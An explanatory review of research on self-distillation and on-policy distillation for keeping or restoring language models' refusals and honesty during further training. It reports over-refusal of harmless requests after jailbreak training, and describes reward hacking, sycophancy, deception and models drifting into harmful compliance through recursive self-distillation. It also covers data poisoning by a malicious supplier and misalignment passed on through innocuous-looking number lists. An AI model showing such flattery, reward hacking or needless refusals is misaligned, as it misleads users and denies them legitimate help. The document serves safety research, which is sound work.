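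Of the experiments in this line of work described here, only those of Yang and colleagues tested refusals, using one set of harmful requests and a keyword search. The others measured ability in mathematics, science, coding, tool use, general knowledge and following instructions. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether answers were factually correct, which is related to honesty but different from it, because a model can be honest and wrong. They did not test whether their model admitted when it was unsure.

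The closest thing to an honesty test in the other work is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on science questions lowered the score from 47.9 to 36.8, while SDFT kept it at 46.5. In Zhu and colleagues' news experiment, training on 400 true statements made the Qwen model considerably more inclined to favour false statements about unrelated subjects. Its score fell from 58.63 to 36.78 with plain fine-tuning and about as far, to 36.54, with Gold-Conditioned Distillation, in which the model learns from a teacher that has the answer in its prompt.

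SDFT kept the score at 53.94 in that experiment, but the model learned few of the facts. A fair test would compare the methods after the model has learned the same number of new facts with each, and would also test refusals and honesty. Until then, a developer who trains a model on its own wording has good reason to expect its style and general skills to survive, but much weaker reason to expect its refusals to. The developer can add replayed refusals to the same training run with either version of SDFT.

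## Restoring earlier conduct after it has been lost

Replay, KL penalties and rewritten answers all act during the new training. Sometimes a developer discovers only afterwards that the model has gained its new skill but no longer does something it used to do well. The developer could repeat the whole training with one of these methods, but adding a short stage in which the earlier model teaches the current one often takes less compute.

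### How the earlier model scores the current one

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from text it has just written. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The current model writes responses to a set of prompts, and the training program records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The earlier model reads each response and computes the probability it would have given to the same token at the same point. It writes nothing itself, so this step is cheap.
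3. Each token receives a reward of ln q − ln p, where q is the earlier model's probability and p is the current model's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The current model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method uses the same comparison, but their teacher model has a demonstration in its prompt. Here both models get the same prompt, and only their weights differ.

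Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sure" 2% of the time before further training and 60% of the time afterward. The reward for "Sure" is then ln(0.02/0.60), or about −3.4. If the model begins with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 90% of the time before the further training and 30% of the time afterward, the reward for "I" is ln(0.90/0.30), or about +1.1.

Later tokens in a response may receive much smaller penalties than early ones. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model made an early mistake on a trick question, but its wrong final answer drew no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text. Harmful responses may work the same way. If a response begins "Sure, here is how", the earlier model might also have continued with instructions, so most of the correction would fall on the opening words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM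 Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) reports this pattern when the teacher is a frozen copy of the model with safety instructions in its prompt. The largest updates were near the early tokens that determine whether the model complies.

### A model trained on company documents

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. They started with Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They measured its knowledge with questions about the documents and used IF-eval to test whether its responses obeyed checkable instructions.

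Training on the documents alone taught the model a lot but nearly halved its IF-eval score. Replay mixed in general chat prompts that the original Qwen3-8B had answered, and every mixture still left the score below its original level. In the last step, the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher for distillation into the model trained on 70% documents and 30% chat, using only the chat prompts. The table gives the scores as percentages.

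| | Questions about the documents | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, followed by distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points. The model's score on the documents also rose by five points, although this stage used no documents. Thinking Machines attribute the gain to some transfer between chat ability and answering questions. Training on raw documents had made the model worse at answering questions, so restoring that ability may have let it use knowledge already in its weights.

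This was a fairly easy repair because replay had already prevented most of the damage. No distillation result is reported for the model that fell to 45%. IF-eval measures whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about refusals or honesty.

### Why a model's own text goes out of date

Thinking Machines also tested whether supervised fine-tuning on a model's own text is harmless. They had Qwen3-32B answer the chat prompts at a temperature of 1, then fine-tuned the same model on the unedited answers. The model's IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate, even though the data contained nothing new to learn and no other writer's style.

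The proposed explanation starts with sampling noise. Any real batch contains some tokens slightly more often than their probabilities warrant, so training on it moves the weights. The stored text then comes from a slightly different model than the one being trained, which makes it off-policy.

On average, the stored text still pulls the model back towards its original probabilities, which probably limits the drift. But it does so only in contexts that the original model's responses reached. When the changed model makes an unusual choice early in a response, the stored text may not cover what follows, and errors can build up. With a falling learning rate, the score eventually stopped dropping, but it didn't recover before training ended.

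On-policy distillation avoids this source of drift. When both models give a token the same probability, its reward is zero, so two identical models produce no update, even when the batch is unrepresentative.

A model's text can go out of date quickly. In *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), researchers saved passages that a student model had written before training and checked them again after 40 updates. The student had become less likely to write 99.15% of them. Training on the old text still had an advantage in longer training runs. A teacher model supplied probabilities for each position, so the student wasn't simply copying its old words.

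Erichson and Dong found that fresh text balanced safety and reasoning better in safety training than a fixed set of the model's own responses. The benefit was largest in small models, and was 8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Repairing refusals

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired a much larger loss of safety in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries and mixed 1,500 harmful examples into the training data, as a malicious data supplier might. The attack success rate rose to 62.1%.

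They then trained this model with two frozen teachers. It learned to match the original Llama's probabilities on harmful prompts. On database tasks, it learned to match its own probabilities from just before the repair, which protected the new skill. Despite the title, their algorithm uses stored examples rather than text generated by the student, so it is closer to a KL penalty applied after the damage. The attack success rate fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on database queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%.

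The repair used Llama's standard chat format, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Guo and colleagues also tested the repaired model in two other formats. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Prompt format | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat format | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Minimal format | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| Custom format | 0.9 | 0.9 |

They interpret the 19.7% as evidence that the repair depends on the prompt. But the original model was almost as vulnerable in that format, so the repair mostly restored the model's earlier conduct, including this weakness.

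The close match in formats that the repair never used is encouraging evidence that it restored more than familiar answers. However, the damaged model's scores in those formats are unknown, so there may have been little to repair. Some damage had probably spread across formats, since harmful training in the minimal format raised the attack success rate in the chat format to 26.6% in another run.

Repair worked poorly when its format differed from that of the harmful training. When the harmful training used the chat format and the repair used the minimal one, the attack success rate in the chat format was still 35.6% after 1,500 repair examples and 26.0% after 6,500. The study did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so the repaired model may also have become too cautious.

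### When a model behaves well until someone applies pressure

A model may answer a plain question correctly but give a wrong answer when the user suggests one, which is a form of sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. In both cases, the model's response to the plain prompt can be used to correct its later behavior. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record that response, add the suggested answer or role-play to the prompt, and fine-tune the model to give the recorded response.

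"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" argues that fixed datasets of good responses become outdated in two ways. If the developer changes the rules for the model's conduct, training on old responses teaches the model the old rules. If the responses came from a weaker model, training on them can make the new model less capable. Consistency training avoids both problems by using the current model to generate new targets just before training.

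They compared these new targets with responses from older models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo in the sycophancy experiment and from Gemini 2.0 Flash in the jailbreak experiment. The results in the table are percentages.

| | Before training | Older model's responses | Own plain-prompt responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After sycophancy training* | | | |
| Avoids a wrong answer suggested by the user | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 |
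| General knowledge | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |
| *After jailbreak training* | | | |
| Attack success rate on ClearHarm | 67.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 89.5 | 82.6 | 77.9 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 98.1 | 87.5 | 73.1 |

Training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses seriously damaged the model's general knowledge. The jailbreak results are less clear. Training on the model's own responses gave the best protection, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help, but they did not test this. A somewhat older source is not always worse. For Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, training on older responses cut attack success on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while training on its own responses cut it to 33.7%.

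Any anchor can become outdated when the rules change, because it deliberately uses an old target. If a developer has decided that the earlier model refused too much, distilling from that model will restore those refusals.

Consistency training treats the current model's response to a plain prompt as correct, so it can't restore conduct that the model has lost on plain prompts too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept a jailbreak example only if the model refused the plain request. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

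*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested the method on models deliberately trained to misbehave. On average, the method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 48.5 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17.5 points, but increased sycophancy by 10.0 points. The sycophantic models often flattered users even on plain prompts, so training spread the flattery to more situations.

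A further test on reward hacking used several related methods that train a model on its own selected or revised responses. Replacing some of those responses with ones from the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved the repair, but using responses from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made it worse. If the model's conduct on plain prompts has also changed, a developer could therefore take the target responses for those prompts from the earlier model. The developer should retest refusals afterwards, because compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

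### What automated researchers found

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad conduct. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The main score combined several tests and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed.

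For sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on the methods. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, although the agents could construct almost any data. When they could also add a KL term that compared the student with a frozen copy of the original model, the best result rose to 18.7%. Without restrictions, it was 26.4%. Each condition had a single run, but the difference between 4.5% and 18.7% is large.

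The frozen copy was the model just before this training, so it was already sycophantic. It could still help because the agents could show it the plain prompt while the student saw the pressured one. They could also use the KL term as an ordinary anchor to protect general ability. The experiment did not separate these two uses, so it doesn't show how much anchoring contributed. The best unrestricted method improved the teacher itself by shifting its internal activity away from sycophancy.

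The agents' shared notes on earlier research also included a recommendation to add unpressured anchor pairs, in which teacher and student see the same plain prompt, so the student practises its ordinary conduct alongside its new resistance to pressure. The best method for reducing deception similarly trained the model on its own answers to neutral questions. That method closed 82% of the gap, but it had several other components, and Chen and colleagues did not test this one separately.

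About 63% of the 1,601 proposed methods included some anchor for general ability, but IF-eval scores fell with all ten selected methods. Five of them, including the one for deception, lost 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was within the margin of error, but a fall in all ten is unlikely to be due to chance. Distilling from the original model on ordinary instructions might recover some of the loss, as it did for Thinking Machines, but it could also bring back the conduct that training had removed.

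### What repair needs that replay does not

Restoring lost behavior can work about as well as preventing the loss. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction-following, one after another, with a specialist teacher for each. Without protection, the model's average score on 14 tests ended 6.2 points below that of a model taught by all five specialists together. Replaying old prompts during each stage, with the previous version of the model as teacher, closed 5.8 points of that gap, and a final repair stage closed 5.9. The repair required a saved copy of the model from every stage. Replay needed only the latest copy, but the number of replay steps grew with the square of the number of stages.

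Simple replay needs only stored prompts and responses. Repair by distillation requires access to the earlier model, or at least to its probabilities, and both models should divide text into the same tokens. Someone also has to notice the loss before it can be repaired, whereas replay can protect conduct that nobody has thought to test.

Prompts used to restore lost behavior don't always have to resemble the tasks that got worse. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that became worse at extracting answers from text, among other things, after reinforcement learning. Distillation from its parent version, using only mathematics and multiple-choice prompts, recovered 81% of the loss across six tests. The model's developers describe what was lost as conventions, which may affect almost any response. Refusals appear mainly on particular requests, so restoring them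 probably requires more closely matched prompts.

The same developers warn that distillation also changed behavior that needed no repair. Guo and colleagues used their second teacher to limit this problem. When they removed it, accuracy on database queries fell from 60.7% to 56.3%. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes a narrower approach, in which earlier versions teach only on problems where they do better than the student, and only on its failed attempts. Recovery was still incomplete, and performance on some tasks got worse.

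On-policy distillation can also fail if the lost conduct has almost disappeared. In the version that scores only sampled tokens, training can't reinforce refusals if the student never begins one. It makes "Sure" less likely as an opening, but the probability moves to other openings the student already uses. Matching the earlier model's whole next-token distribution helps, as does some supervised fine-tuning on the earlier model's refusals before distillation.

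Lost facts may be harder to restore than lost habits. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four student models learned a procedure, and their success rate rose from near zero to over 95%. When the answers depended on facts the models didn't know, the rate never exceeded about 30%. A repaired model might therefore regain the habit of correcting a user's mistake without regaining the knowledge needed to do it.

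It is also unclear how long a repair lasts. Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment soon spread again when training continued without a KL penalty, and the same could happen if a repaired model were trained again on the data that damaged it. Thinking Machines suggest alternating between new training and distillation, but their experiment included only one repair.

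## Repeating self-distillation over many rounds

Developers update their models repeatedly, so a self-distillation method may have to work for dozens of rounds. Over those rounds, they can keep the same teacher or update it along with the student. A fixed teacher doesn't reflect what the student has since learned, but updating the teacher can pass the student's mistakes on to it.

### Frozen, moving and replaced teachers

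A frozen teacher keeps the weights it had before training began. At the other extreme, the developer copies the student's weights into the teacher after every update, so the two differ only in the extra text in the teacher's prompt. The usual compromise is a moving average, which shifts the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's at each update. If each update moves them 5% of the way, the starting weights make up less than half of the teacher after 14 updates. At 0.1%, this takes nearly 700 updates.

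A made-up example shows how the choice can affect refusals. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.95, and the teacher's prompt contains a cue, a few extra words that make refusal slightly less likely. Such shifts are easiest to add up in log-odds, defined as ln[p/(1 − p)] for a probability p. The model starts at ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The cue lowers the log-odds by 0.4, and in every round the student learns to match the teacher exactly.

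With a frozen teacher, the target log-odds of refusal are always 2.94 − 0.4 = 2.54, or a probability of about 0.93, so further rounds change nothing. With a replaced teacher, each round starts where the last one ended, so the log-odds after n rounds are 2.94 − 0.4n. The model refuses with probability 0.79 after four rounds and 0.44 after eight.

A moving average only slows the decline. If the teacher's log-odds move 5% of the way towards the student's after each round, they fall by 0.02 per round, and the student reaches 0.44 after 141 rounds instead of eight.

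A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss the decline. With the replaced teacher, no single round changes the model by more than about 0.02 nats, but after eight rounds the divergence from the original model is 0.62 nats. It therefore makes sense to keep a frozen copy of the original to measure drift, even if another model does the teaching.

### Comparing the three in practice

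Shenfeld and colleagues tried all three kinds of teacher for learning from demonstrations. Training with a frozen teacher was stable, but the student learned less because the teacher never improved. When the student served as its own teacher, small random changes in token probabilities compounded until training broke down. A moving-average teacher gave the best results.

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested more schedules by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. They gave the teacher a successful answer where possible, as in SDPO. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers.

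| Teacher | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced at every step | Training failed | – |
| Replaced every 2 steps | 22.5 | – |
| Replaced every 50 steps | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| Moving 4% per step | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Frozen from the start | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Replaced only after checks | – | 80.6 |

Replacing the teacher with a copy of the student every 50 steps worked best at first but later failed completely. The replacement at step 150 happened to copy the student during an unstable period. By step 189 the model was repeating itself and got nothing right. Later replacements copied the broken student, so the model never recovered. The same schedule failed in all three chemistry runs and all three biology runs, but not on physics or tool use.

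Guo, Bi and colleagues address this by replacing the teacher only when three conditions are met. The teacher must have stayed frozen for a minimum period, the student's recent success rate must clearly exceed its rate at the last replacement, and the student's longest responses must not be too much longer than average. On chemistry, these conditions allowed three replacements, the last at step 130. The teacher then stayed frozen for 170 steps while the student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%.

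These experiments measured ability. The best comparison for safety comes from *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tried to make models handle harmful requests in languages such as Bengali and Swahili as safely as those in English. The student saw a request in one language, while the teacher also saw the English version and an instruction to reason in English. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B as percentages, with attack success rates averaged over ten languages.

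| Teacher | Attack success, MultiJail | Attack success, PKU-SafeRLHF | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.68 | 22.08 | 64.65 |
| Frozen | 10.04 | 7.62 | 66.76 |
| Moving 1% per update | 12.03 | 6.70 | 65.59 |
| Moving 2% per update | 14.67 | 6.74 | 64.62 |
| Moving 5% per update | 35.49 | 22.24 | 58.46 |

With the fastest-moving teacher, the model was less safe on MultiJail after safety training than before it. But Qin and colleagues count unusable answers as successful attacks, and the model's general knowledge also fell, so part of the increase in successful attacks may come from incoherent answers.

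A frozen teacher suits this task because the earlier model already behaves as desired and training only has to spread that behavior to other languages. If the aim is to learn something the earlier model can't do, a frozen teacher is more likely to hold the student back. This explains only some of the disagreement between experiments. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), a teacher that moved 5% per update damaged reasoning more than a frozen one did, likely because of a feedback loop like the one behind SDPO's collapse, except that this one amplified the student's confidence. *It Takes Two* (2026), on teaching models to handle private information properly, found that a frozen teacher became outdated and used a moving average of 0.1% per update instead.

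The critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) still lists as an open problem how update rules compare when the teacher's prompt contains the same extra information.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* another way that repeated training on a model's own text can go wrong, known as model collapse. When each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one, rare content disappears first, and the output eventually becomes repetitive or meaningless.

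Sampling is one reason rare responses can disappear over repeated rounds. If a model gives a certain response once in a thousand times, there is a 61% chance that 500 samples will contain no example of it. The next generation then has no example to learn from. Behavior that a model shows only in unusual situations could disappear in the same way.

Late-stage collapse is easy to notice because the model stops producing sensible text, but a model can also stop refusing requests it used to refuse while still writing fluently.

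### Progressive misalignment

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that behaved safely on every training prompt and trained them only on their own responses, using context distillation with a teacher replaced after every update. The models still became willing to answer most harmful requests.

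The main experiments used two models with 14 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 20 harmful prompts, and both models at first either refused each one or gave a safe answer. The teacher also saw one of three short cues:

- "Excellent", a word of praise with no obvious bearing on whether to refuse.
- "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the requests.
- "Do not help with my request", a control that should make the model safer.

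Abdel Sadek and colleagues first checked the cues on the untrained models. Adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a harmful request left the rate of compliance about the same or lowered it.

They then trained the models in two ways. In the on-policy version, which works like the 2026 version of SDFT, the student answers without the cue, and training minimizes KL(student‖teacher) on that answer. The teacher's context includes the cue, presented as a reply to the answer. In the off-policy version, the teacher gets the cue first and writes the answer, and training minimizes KL(teacher‖student). Each update used one prompt and one response, and the updated model then served as both teacher and student.

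Two benchmarks measured the outcome, and neither included training prompts. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe questions, and its own judge, based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, classifies each response as a refusal or compliance. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful prompts, and Qwen3 14B scored the responses from 0 to 1 for harmfulness.

With off-policy training and the cue "Excellent", compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4, after only six and four passes through the 20 prompts, respectively. "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". With the control cue, harmful compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level.

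The models' scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not get worse, so a developer who tested only abilities would not have noticed the change. The checks that Guo, Bi and colleagues use before replacing a teacher might not have detected it either, since they measure task success and response length.

#### Other prompts and simulated users

Even when only five of the 20 prompts were harmful, off-policy training still raised compliance on SORRY-Bench to 71.7% for Qwen3 and 89.6% for Phi-4. On-policy training with the same mixture made Qwen3 safer, lowering its compliance to 14.0%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment on their own, but some specially selected ones did.

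Compliance also rose more than harmfulness in some runs. After on-policy training on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31.1% to 48.1%, but its StrongREJECT score rose only from 10.6% to 17.4%. Some of the answers counted as compliant may therefore have been of little use to someone planning harm.

In a more realistic experiment, a frozen Qwen3 8B model played a user and wrote new feedback for each prompt. One version of the user was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both were instructed to accept refusals and never press for an answer, and early in training they praised the model for refusing. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% with off-policy training and 55% with on-policy training.

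However, the on-policy users had to respond positively to anything, so they would have praised both harmful answers and refusals. Many real users with good intentions would object if the model began to give dangerous instructions. The experiment does not show whether such objections would stop the decline.

#### Larger models changed more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated off-policy training with "Excellent" on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest became slightly safer, and the increase in harmful compliance generally grew with size. The largest model's scores rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. The 14-billion-parameter model's SORRY-Bench score rose by 66 points in the main experiment, so the trend on that benchmark seems to level off, perhaps because scores can't go above 100%.

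The proposed reason is that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so a cue changes the teacher's probabilities more and gives the student more to learn from. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so they had less room to get worse.

#### A possible cause

During training, the model's probabilities moved away from the original's mainly in the first few tokens of each response, where earlier research also found most of the effect of safety training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes how the teacher begins a response, the student learns this change, and repetition amplifies it. On this account, the control cue would be harmless because it concentrates probability on openings that lead to refusals.

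This is a hypothesis, and simple compounding doesn't fully explain the results. In the log-odds illustration, the cue makes refusal less likely from the start. In the experiment, the harmless cues initially left compliance unchanged or reduced it. If every round had repeated that first effect, the models would not have become more harmful. The cue must either have changed in effect during training or have shifted probability between openings in a way that the compliance rate didn't yet show.

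#### How far the result reaches

The reported figures are close to the worst outcome of each run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested saved versions of each model on separate harmful questions and selected the one with the highest combined score for harmful compliance. They excluded versions in which more than 5% of responses were broken, since long training eventually made the models repeat themselves or echo the feedback. A developer who stopped training at another point might see a smaller effect. Selection is unlikely to explain the main result, though, because the control cue didn't produce a similar rise. The experiments covered only two model families and no models above 32 billion parameters.

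In the main experiments, the teacher was always the model in training, so the result is not evidence against fixed anchors. In a separate test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher at the original weights, again with off-policy training and "Excellent", and compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 safe answers lowered it slightly.

They did not test whether adding a KL penalty towards the original model would make a replaced teacher safe. The earlier illustration suggests the penalty's strength would matter. There, the refusal probability settles at about 0.90 if a new-to-old penalty on the same requests has half the weight of the distillation loss, and at about 0.26 if it has a tenth of the weight.

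### Learning from what users say next

Training with simulated users resembles a method for learning from real conversations in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026). The teacher is the current model, with the user's next message added to its prompt. If a user complains that an answer should have been only yes or no, the teacher gives the unwanted words a lower probability, and the student learns to leave them out.

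They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations selected for useful feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following checkable instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA hardly changed. They did not measure refusals, so these results can't rule out the kind of damage that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. The responses in the conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so although the teacher changed with the student, the student's changes did not affect the text it trained on.

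In another experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained for 1,500 interactions on its own responses to a simulated user. A new preference was added every 500 interactions, and the model kept the earlier preferences as it learned new ones. Training with a changing teacher can therefore preserve behavior for a while, at least when the feedback continues to support it.

The same method can quickly reverse a model's behavior. A simulated user preferred short, casual answers for the first 250 interactions, then detailed, professional ones, and a 4-billion-parameter model soon switched to the second style. This is useful for matching a user's taste, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behavior in the same way, because the method does not distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it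 interprets feedback, but did not test this.

They also found that unrelated messages teach the model very little. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the second message barely changed the probabilities of the words in the email. This seems to conflict with the large effect of "I like Owls". Repetition might explain the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same phrase with the same 20 prompts throughout training, whereas unrelated messages in real conversations vary, so their small effects may partly cancel out.

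### Approaching new behavior in small steps

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anchored Learning, which uses a moving target for a different purpose. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on the new task in the ordinary way and freezes that copy. Training then starts again from the original model. In each round, the current model trains on the new data to match a target that lies between itself and the frozen copy.

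The name can mislead, because the frozen model is the newly fine-tuned one. The method therefore draws the model towards the new behavior, and its benefit comes from taking smaller steps. If α is the weight of the frozen copy and the target averages the two models' probabilities, then

KL(target‖current) ≤ α KL(frozen‖current).

With α = 0.5, each target is at most half as far from the current model as the frozen copy is, by this measure. But repeated rounds still move the model toward the frozen copy. Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and the frozen, fine-tuned copy refuses it 30% of the time. If the model matched each target exactly on that request, its refusal rate would fall to 62.5% after one round and about 32% after five.

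In practice, the model learns to match the targets only on the new data, so its behavior on other prompts can stay closer to the original. Wang, Sun and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve artificial school mathematics problems in five rounds, with α = 0.5 and averaged logits. The table compares its percentage score on that task with its average percentage score on six tests of older abilities.

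| | New task | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.4 | 57.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate ten times lower | 93.0 | 49.6 |
| KL penalty towards the original | 60.6 | 11.9 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 |

Lowering the learning rate in plain fine-tuning achieved most of the benefit of Anchored Learning, which typically took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The advantage of Anchored Learning was clearer when the model learned three tasks in turn. After the third, it still solved 70.0% of the mathematics problems from the first, compared with 33.0% after plain fine-tuning at the lower learning rate. But its score on the second task, medical calculations, fell from 51.2% to 29.7% during training on the third. None of the tests included harmful requests, so a developer using the method would still need to check that the fine-tuned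 copy refuses them before training the model toward it.

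## Flaws the earlier model passes on

A new model trained on an earlier model's responses copies any fault visible in them. It can also pick up faults from responses that look harmless. The settings a developer uses to sample the responses can make a fault more common than it was in the earlier model.

### Faults that a reader can see

Developers can do the most about faults that are visible in the responses. GR-SAP's corrections worked because a judge model could recognize the bad responses. Even an imperfect judge helps. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses contain a fault and the judge finds 90% of them. Removing those 900 leaves 100 faulty responses among 9,100, so a model that showed the fault as often as its training data does would show it about 1.1% of the time instead of 10%.

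A judge that reads one response at a time can catch a fault only if a single response reveals it. A model that praises every essay may give plausible reasons each time, and the judge will then accept every response. The flattery becomes obvious only when someone compares the model's responses to strong and weak essays.

The essay *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains why distillation gives developers more control than the training that produced the teacher. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring rule. Filtering out those attempts is difficult because training still rewards the ones the filter misses. In distillation, the teacher is frozen, so it no longer adapts to the filter, and the developer can choose prompts on which it behaves well.

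The same essay gives reasons this might fail. Some bad responses may be too subtle for any judge to notice. The student might also reconstruct much of the teacher's internal structure, including whatever makes it unsafe, even if every response it trains on is acceptable. Redwood Research's proposal assumes a student that starts without the problem, such as the original base model. But self-distillation often starts from the flawed model, and training on clean data doesn't automatically remove a flaw already in the weights.

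### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a model can acquire a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. They call this subliminal learning. Their experiments have four steps:

1. They give a copy of a model some trait, either through an instruction in its prompt or through fine-tuning. This copy is the teacher.
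2. The teacher responds to prompts unrelated to the trait, for instance by continuing a list of numbers.
3. A filter removes responses in the wrong format and, for some kinds of text, anything that might refer to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining responses and test it for the trait.

In one experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love owls. The student trained for ten epochs on 10,000 lists of numbers the teacher had generated. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

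Cloud and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They had it generate lists of numbers, removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the lists. Almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students trained on lists from two well-behaved models.

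Another experiment used data more like real replay data. The misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning. The filter dropped wrong answers and any response that GPT-4.1 flagged as even mildly suspicious, which removed 56% of the teacher's responses. After the student trained on the rest, about 8% of its answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, and some of them recommended murder.

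Several results make it unlikely that the filters missed subtle references to the trait. When the researchers put the same number lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training it on them, its favorite animal did not change. A model asked to identify the hidden trait from the data did no better than chance. Teachers that passed a trait to copies of themselves mostly failed to pass it to other models, though any of them should have been able to read a hidden reference.

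### Why a shared starting point matters

Of the four OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other. These two reportedly began from the same initial weights, and a theorem in the same paper helps explain why that matters.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d to those weights. For some unrelated prompt, let g be the gradient of the output, which lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output on that prompt changes by about g·d, the sum of the products of matching entries. A student training to match the new output changes its own weights in proportion to (g·d)g. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

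(g·d)g · d = (g·d)² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless g·d is zero. If the student had started from different weights, its gradient would differ from the teacher's and the overlap would no longer be a square. To a first approximation, the student would then be learning to imitate the teacher as it was before acquiring the trait.

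The theorem covers one small training step on complete outputs. The experiments used many steps on filtered samples, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

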